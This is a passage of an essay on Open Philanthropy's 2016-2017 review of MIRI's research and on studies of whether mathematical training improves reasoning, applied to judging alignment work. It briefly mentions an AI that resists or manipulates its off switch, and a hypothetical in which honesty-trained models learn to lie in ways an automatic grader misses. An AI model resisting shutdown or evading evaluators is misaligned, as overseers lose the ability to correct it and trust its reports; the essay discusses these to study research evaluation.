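Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Soares how likely the reviewers were to call each paper good, bad or "meh". Soares stressed that he had not thought hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the outside reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One did not find it particularly interesting, the other was "not extremely impressed" |
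| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | One found gaps in the proof, the other thought it added very little |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | An important milestone |

Soares also gave *Optimal Predictors* a 25% chance of a good outside review, but Open Philanthropy did not publish the paper's reviews.

If we count the two reviews of *Inductive Coherence* as "meh", the two of *Asymptotic Convergence* as "bad" and the single review of the HOL paper as "good", then the probability Soares gave to the whole set of verdicts was

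0.6 × 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0044

Someone who knew nothing and gave each verdict a one-in-three chance would have scored (1/3)^5 ≈ 0.0041, practically the same as Soares. The HOL paper lowered his score the most, because he had thought a good review of it unlikely. With only five reviews, reclassifying one changes the score a lot, so these scores are weak evidence of how well he understood his critics.

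His written predictions were more specific and on the whole better. He expected reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* to find the mathematics correct but to wonder whether it was hard and what it was for, and most of them did. He expected complaints that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored standard simplifications, and an outside reviewer and an adviser made them. But he also said he would be quite surprised if the reviewers found serious technical flaws, and the gaps in Lemma 7 were serious enough for the reviewer to doubt the main theorem.

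MIRI had also warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long conversations, whether or not it had made real progress. The warning is relevant to how much the reviews should count. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if MIRI had made real progress and 90% of the time if it hadn't. A reader who starts at even odds and learns that they were unimpressed should lower the chance of real progress only to

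0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 47%

If the warning was right, the reviews were weak evidence against MIRI, and MIRI could take little credit for having predicted them. The HOL paper gives some reason to doubt the warning, though, because its reviewer was impressed without having had a long conversation with MIRI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, gave a reason why good work might look unimpressive. In an email written before the reviews, which Soares reprints, he argued that any technique people could really use in a safe AI would have a very simple core, explainable in about three paragraphs. A reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought difficult proofs mark the places where researchers are still confused.

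Yudkowsky's example was an AI with an off switch. People joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding the switch. It is a step forward to see the open problem, which is how to design an agent that neither resists the switch nor tries to get someone to press it. Stuart Armstrong proposed a solution that failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as progress because students who know of it won't make the same mistake.

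Yudkowsky is probably right that difficulty is a poor measure of value, and Open Philanthropy did ask the outside reviewers how hard the results were to get. But trivial ideas look simple too. He cited the theory of causal models as an idea with a simple core, and people can recognise its worth because scientists in many fields now use it. In 2016 reviewers had no comparable use of MIRI's ideas to judge by.

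### The adviser who knew the subject best

Christiano had thought about alignment longest of the four advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply and see better how MIRI's research could help. If so, the other advisers' doubts should count for less.

People who find a subject promising are more likely to spend years on it, so the person who has studied it longest will often be a supporter, even if the subject produces nothing useful. Christiano had also worked with MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked for recent papers partly to avoid assessing work he had helped to write.

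Both explanations fit what happened, and one adviser's opinion can't show which is right. A better test would be to choose people with no view on the subject, have them study it for a year, and see whether their opinion of it rose. Dewey's 100 hours come closest to this, and he remained unconvinced. But he had worked with MIRI before, and 100 hours is very little compared with the years Christiano had spent. Even Christiano, who later developed his own search for worst cases, was not an uncritical supporter. One adviser who doubted that Gödel's obstacle would matter in practice cited an article by him.

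### Dewey's estimate and the grant of 2017

Dewey explained his doubts in a 2017 essay. He put the case for MIRI's approach in a form he found fairly persuasive. If nobody has a satisfactory account of how an AI should reason, its designers will make many mistakes, and in a very powerful system even small mistakes could be catastrophic. In reply, Soares gave the example of a design decision in the C programming language from the early 1970s. C marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. That choice looked minor, but it was still causing security flaws decades later.

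Dewey gave the approach about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it reached maturity and few other kinds of alignment research existed. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. AIXI, a formal model of a perfect learner and the best-known example, had inspired a few researchers, but he didn't think anyone had applied it to real systems. He also thought more AI researchers would have become enthusiastic about the work if it were very promising.

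He then halved his estimate to 10%, because he expected another approach to make MIRI's largely unnecessary. In that approach, developers would train AI systems on human examples and human approval, so that the systems learned to reason in ways people endorse. He was about 75% confident that it was more promising than MIRI's.

Dewey saw a problem with judging research by experts' enthusiasm for it. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers supported it. He attributed this to poor communication and social distance. He did not explain AI researchers' lack of interest the same way, because the 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and had praised one of them. The distinction is fair, but it again rests on very few reviewers.

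Dewey thought a 10% chance that MIRI's researchers were right was enough reason to continue some of this research, since hardly anyone else would pay for it. He also thought they knew the subject too well for him to put that chance as low as 1%.

Logical induction was making a better impression than the papers that led to it. MIRI (2016) had already argued that the two papers the reviewers liked least were important steps towards it. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the first grant and not far below the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016.

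MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant. A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work.

In the discussion under MIRI's fundraising post, one critic argued that the institute began to resemble a mystical tradition if it couldn't persuade even Dewey. He bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of MIRI would be no more favourable. He lost, and the winner asked him to send the money to MIRI.

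The bet was about what Open Philanthropy would think, so its outcome doesn't show that the research was valuable. The new review improved Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI's technical ability, but one enthusiastic expert is a small sample, as were the few lukewarm ones. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2.65 million over two years and wrote in its note on that grant that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

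### MIRI's change of course

In 2015 Soares had set MIRI an ambitious benchmark for 2020, a mathematical account of an ideal agent that is itself part of the world it reasons about. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its main effort moved in 2017 to new research directions that relied heavily on engineering, and stayed there until 2020. After several years of reconsidering its options, MIRI made policy and public communication its priority.

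MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had become increasingly pessimistic about humanity solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. MIRI eliminated its agent foundations team because of the new strategy. Abram Demski, who had helped to write *Inductive Coherence*, reported the team's elimination in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), when he had been out of work for a little over a month. Others, including Altair, have continued the research.

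MIRI gave a shortage of time as its reason, so this was not necessarily a concession that the reviewers had been right. A theory can be necessary and still take too long to develop. This is compatible with the advisers' view in 2016 that the work was least likely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

Nobody can yet assess the advisers' judgement of relevance, because that would require knowing which research will make very capable systems safe. Companies now train their AI systems partly on human approval, broadly as Dewey expected. If that proves sufficient for safety, his 10% will seem too high. If such systems fail because nobody understood how they reason, MIRI will have been right about the danger, but people will still disagree about whether logical induction could have led to the missing theory.

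## Does mathematical training improve judgement outside mathematics?

Nearly everyone who judged MIRI's work in 2016 had advanced technical training, but they could not settle whether the work mattered. Two well-known alignment researchers disagree about how much this training matters in a recruit.

John Wentworth blames the alignment field's drift towards easy problems mostly on selection, but he also thinks the field has recruited the wrong people. According to *The Field of AI Alignment*, most newcomers have been ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, who see no way to approach the hard problems, whereas physicists, in his experience, tend to see one immediately. He thinks the work requires roughly the technical level of a physics postdoc, a researcher who has recently finished a doctorate. He doesn't think the doctorate itself matters, since he has only a first degree, but after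 trying to train people he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is much less hopeful that talent proven in other fields will carry over to alignment. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that "geniuses" from fields with tight feedback loops, where people soon find out which results are good, may not do equally great work without that feedback. They also chose a field where others could easily see their talent, which may not be where humanity most needed it. He expects that such people, if paid $5 million each to work on alignment, "cannot tell the difference between good and bad work". He concedes that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading, especially those still in their twenties, have a better chance of contributing than someone picked at random.

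These claims are partly about different abilities, because someone might see how to approach a problem but judge other people's attempts poorly. Both rest on personal impressions, but the question is becoming practical. In a 2026 online discussion, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mathematician reports that senior colleagues are leaving for AI companies, some without having thought about the dangers at all. One participant thinks mathematics is probably good training for alignment because it teaches habits of thought that are useful elsewhere, but wouldn't spend most of the training time on it.

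Psychologists call it "transfer" when someone applies a skill learned in one field to problems in another, and they have measured it for more than a century.

### Eleven puzzles

Cresswell and Speelman (2020), in *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, gave 11 puzzles to 197 people at an Australian university. On most of the puzzles, people tend to make the same mistake. The five groups tested ranged from first-year students with weak school mathematics, who were taking one compulsory course, to research academics in the mathematical sciences.

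In the four-card task, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a D, another letter, a 3 and a 7. The rule is "if the letter is D, then the number is 3", and the task is to choose exactly the cards one must turn over to find out whether it is true. The answer is the D and the 7, because a 7 with a D on its back would break the rule. Many people choose the D and the 3, but the 3 can't break the rule, whatever letter is on its back.

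In the hospital problem, about 45 babies are born each day in a large hospital and about 15 in a small one. Over a year, which hospital has more days on which more than 60% of the babies are boys? The small one does, because small samples tend to stray further from the average, but many people answer that the numbers will be about the same. If boys and girls are equally likely, the chance of such a day is about 15% in the small hospital and 7% in the large one, or roughly 55 days a year against 25.

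Two more puzzles help show where the groups differed. In one, driver A covers 100 miles at a steady 50 mph, while driver B drives the first 50 miles at 45 mph and the rest at 55. B finishes just over a minute later because B spends longer at the slower speed, although the two seem to tie. In the other, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, George is not, and the question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell.

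| Correct answers | Weak school mathematics (62 people) | Fair to good (27) | Strong first-years (34) | Strong second-years (44) | Academics (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cards | 5% | 4% | 12% | 39% | 37% |
| Two drivers | 16% | 19% | 56% | 64% | 73% |
| Jack, Anne and George | 19% | 19% | 29% | 48% | 53% |
| Hospitals | 32% | 48% | 44% | 52% | 47% |

People with more mathematical training generally did better and took somewhat longer. Of the academic mathematicians in the study, 37% solved the four-card logic puzzle, far more than the roughly 10% typical of the general population, but most still got it wrong. Nearly half of the academics missed the puzzle about Anne, which needs only a proof by cases, a technique they must use constantly.

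The differences on the hospital problem were not statistically significant. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate advantage for the academics, but Cresswell and Speelman also ran a Bayesian comparison, which favoured "no difference" by about 15 to 1. They point out that the problem requires some knowledge of sampling, which not every mathematician acquires.

The three most trained groups did not differ significantly in total score, even though the academics had doctorates and the students were in their first two years at university. Some people in these groups got everything right, so harder puzzles might have separated the groups. That can't be the whole explanation, because the academics did no better than second-year students on the card puzzle, where they had plenty of room to score higher.

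### Selection or training

People who already reason carefully may be more likely to choose and complete advanced mathematics, so the gaps in the table don't show that mathematics taught anyone to reason.

An invented example shows how large a gap selection can produce by itself. Suppose that 30% of school-leavers reason carefully enough to solve a certain puzzle, and that no course changes this. If 60% of the careful ones go on to advanced mathematics, and only 10% of the others do, the proportions who can solve the puzzle are

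advanced mathematics: (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

everyone else: (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 16%

This is nearly as large as the gap between the academics and the weakest students on the question about the two drivers. Cresswell and Speelman say their results fit either explanation. Telling the explanations apart requires testing the same people before and after they study.

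Anyone deciding whether alignment researchers should spend three years learning mathematics needs to know whether the training makes people reason carefully or careful reasoners tend to choose mathematics. The distinction may not matter much to a company hiring a reviewer, since a careful reasoner is useful whatever made her careful.

### One year of school mathematics

*Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) tested the same English sixth-formers, aged about 16, twice over the first year of an optional two-year course. Of the 82 who took part both times, 44 studied mathematics and 38 studied English literature but not mathematics. Each answered 32 questions about abstract rules like the one in the card task.

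A person might accept any of four inferences from the rule "if the letter is D, then the number is 3". The last column shows how the mathematics students changed over the year, with the size of the change in standard deviations.

| What one learns | Inference | Valid? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter is D | The number is 3 | Yes | Accepted more often (0.41) |
| The letter is not D | The number is not 3 | No | Accepted less often (0.61) |
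| The number is 3 | The letter is D | No | Accepted less often (0.47) |
| The number is not 3 | The letter is not D | Yes | Accepted less often (0.45) |

The literature students showed no significant change on any of the four. Before the courses, the mathematics students had scored higher on tests of intelligence and of resisting tempting wrong answers, but when Attridge and Inglis adjusted for this, the groups still differed in how they changed. The mathematics students had no lessons in logic, and only one of 929 questions in recent examinations for their course contained an explicit "if … then".

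A year of mathematics seemed to change how these students reasoned. It made them better at rejecting invalid inferences, but it also made them reject more of the valid inferences in the bottom row, which logicians call modus tollens. Psychologists call this the "defective" reading of "if", in which the rule applies only when the letter is a D. The mistakes made by the academics in Australia look similar. Of the 19 who got the card task wrong, about 10 turned over only the D.

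Attridge and Inglis suggest that the habit comes from solving equations, where students assume one line and work out the next. They rarely have to reason backwards from a false conclusion until they meet proof by contradiction, which the course didn't include. Attridge (2013), in *Advanced Mathematics and Deductive Reasoning Skills*, also followed mathematics undergraduates and found that they too moved towards the defective reading, although one might expect from this explanation that a university course would correct the habit. She found no change in how mathematics students reasoned about questions with everyday content instead of letters and numbers.

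The journal article concludes that Plato may have had a point in believing that arithmetic made even dull people quicker. Attridge's thesis concludes that the evidence doesn't support the general theory. The disagreement is largely over whether a change that isn't straightforwardly towards correct logic counts as an improvement. For judging alignment claims, the lack of change on everyday content seems the more important result, because such claims are rarely about abstract material like letters on cards.

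Even the clear improvements are less useful than they look. The inference in the third row of the table can also arise in alignment research. If a training method makes a model honest, the model will pass a test of honesty. If the model passes, it doesn't follow that the method made it honest, and a mathematically trained reader is right to reject the inference as a proof. But this is also Polya's basic pattern of plausible reasoning, in which the result makes the claim more credible. Students get credit for rejecting the conclusion when a question is about whether it *must* follow. A reviewer of alignment research has to reject the proof but still count the result as evidence, and these tests don't measure whether mathematics students can do both.

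Students in the study also chose their own subjects, so the same year of mathematics might benefit people less if they did not want to take it.

### Psychologists and chemists

Graduate training is a better comparison for researchers who enter alignment as adults. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested psychology, medicine, law and chemistry students at the University of Michigan when they began their studies and again two years later.

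Some questions were about sampling. One was why the leading baseball batter two weeks into a season often averages about .450, although nobody has ever finished a season with that average. The best answer is that an extreme early score may be a fluke. Others were about confounding, where something other than the supposed cause explains a result. In one, a mayor defends his police chief by saying that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief was appointed. The most damaging reply is that crime fell by 18% over the same period in the two nearest cities of similar size. Separate questions tested "if … then" reasoning, mostly in realistic settings.

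The table gives each field's average gain in the two-year study, divided by the standard deviation of individual gains, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Field | Students | Sampling and confounding | "If … then" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Medicine | 87 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Law | 77 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.33 |
| Chemistry | 18 | Under 0.24 (not significant) | Under 0.24 (not significant) |

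A smaller comparison of first-year and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave similar results. Students in the social branches of psychology averaged 40.5% on sampling and confounding in their first year and 64.2% in their third. Chemistry students went from 29.0% to 33.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Psychology students in the natural-science branches, such as physiology, did not improve either, although there were only 17 of them.

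Selection is a less likely explanation for these results than for the Australian ones. The Michigan study followed the same people over time, few dropped out except in chemistry, and those who stayed had started at about the same level on both kinds of question. Lehman and colleagues think the difference comes from what students practise. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with uncertain causes and with people who differ in many ways at once. Chemists, at least in their first two years, mostly study causes that produce their effects every time, and they take no statistics.

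No mathematicians took part, so applying this to theorists is an inference. Pure mathematics seems closer to chemistry in this respect, because its examples don't have confounded causes or noisy measurements. However, Attridge and Inglis mention a later American study in which science students who took more mathematics courses improved more at "if … then" reasoning, though the study used only four questions. They also describe an experiment in which 40 hours of teaching in formal logic produced no significant improvement on card tasks.

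Whether a skill transfers, then, depends on the skill. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) gave some people a four-page explanation of why large samples are more reliable than small ones, and showed others the rule applied to three example problems. Both kinds of training led people to use statistical reasoning more often and better on everyday questions, and those who had seen examples from one area improved just as much in other areas. Trained participants had received a hint that the rule might help, but a further experiment suggested that statistics training also helps when people answer questions in a different setting. A theorist who has never thought much about sampling might therefore learn the basics quickly, especially as she already knows the mathematics.

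### When to trust an expert's intuition

People who know a rule don't always use it. In a 1971 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, statisticians and experts on research methods, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes for realistic experiments. When they relied on intuition, they chose badly and broke rules they knew.

Kahneman spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions go wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions are remarkably good. They explored their disagreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if her environment is regular enough to be predictable and she has had a good opportunity to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise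 emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

Chess meets both conditions. Strong players spend about a decade learning to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and they find out within hours whether a move was good. Nurses in intensive care for newborns could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, using signs they could not at first describe. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would succeed. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt that he knew each candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

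Mathematicians' intuition about mathematics meets these conditions fairly well, since proofs eventually correct many of their guesses. In alignment, people get quick feedback only on claims about current models, and what they learn may not hold for the next generation.

This is close to Yudkowsky's point about tight feedback loops, and it supports his doubts about geniuses from other fields. But it counts just as much against his own judgement. He writes that funders can't recognise good alignment work unless he is there to evaluate everything, yet he has had no more chance than they have to see which ideas work on the systems he fears. He would be somewhat more hopeful about promising large payments for good work once it exists, but someone would still have to recognise it.

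Wentworth's impression of physicists may have a similar weakness. A commenter on his essay suspected that physicists do well because experiments correct them. Without such correction, a promising approach can mislead, as Turner's did when he started with optimal policies.

When intuition is unreliable, one option is to calculate instead. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study. Theorists may have an advantage here because they are comfortable turning judgements into formulas. However, the formulas in Meehl's review came from cases with known outcomes, and the most important alignment claims have no such cases to draw on.

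### Reading a messy experiment

Suppose a laboratory claims that a new kind of honesty training makes language models lie less. It builds six models from different random starting points, gives three of them the honesty training, and tests each model in 1,000 conversations. The untreated models lie in 7%, 10% and 13% of conversations, an average of 10%, and the treated models lie in 4%, 6% and 11%, an average of 7%.

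The 6,000 conversations come from only six models, and models vary a good deal from one training run to the next. If we treat each model as a single observation, the three-point gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so chance could easily have produced it. The gap would be more than four times its standard error if all the conversations were independent. As in the hospital problem, small samples vary widely, and here each group has three models instead of 15 babies.

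Even with many more models, the cause would be uncertain. The treated models received extra training, and perhaps any extra training would have reduced lying. To find out, the laboratory could give another set of models the same amount of ordinary training. If those models also lied in 7% of conversations, there would be no reason to credit the honesty method for the reduction.

Then there is the measurement. Suppose another AI system decides what counts as a lie, and catches 80% of plain lies but only 40% of evasive ones. If the untreated models really lie in 12.5% of conversations, always plainly, the measured rate is

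12.5% × 0.8 = 10%

If the treated models lie exactly as often, but 60% of their lies are evasive, the measured rate is

12.5% × (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7%

The training would have taught the models to lie less detectably, and the laboratory would have reported an improvement.

A theorist could do all this arithmetic in her head, and would certainly notice that a fall in measured lying doesn't prove that the method works. She also needs to suspect these particular explanations, and to do that she has to know that training runs vary, that extra training has side effects and that automatic graders miss evasive answers. A psychologist would probably ask about the control group sooner, but might need help understanding how the models were trained. A machine-learning engineer who has watched many training runs might be the first to ask why there were only three runs in each group.

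None of the studies of transfer tested anyone's judgement of alignment research. They used short puzzles with known answers, and most of their participants were students. They also provide little evidence about Wentworth's claim, because avoiding a standard mistake is a different skill from finding a way into a problem that nobody has yet framed well. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* described the mathematician's job as inventing languages for things people previously couldn't see. The card task doesn't measure that skill, which may be the one alignment needs.

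Researchers could test part of this question by planting flaws of sampling, confounding, measurement and deduction in a set of alignment papers and asking theorists, psychologists and machine-learning engineers to find them. If they first gave a randomly chosen half of the theorists a few days of teaching in experimental methods, they would also learn how much that training reduces any weakness the theorists have in finding flaws. The test could include only flaws its designers already knew about, so it would not show who can tell whether a sound result matters.
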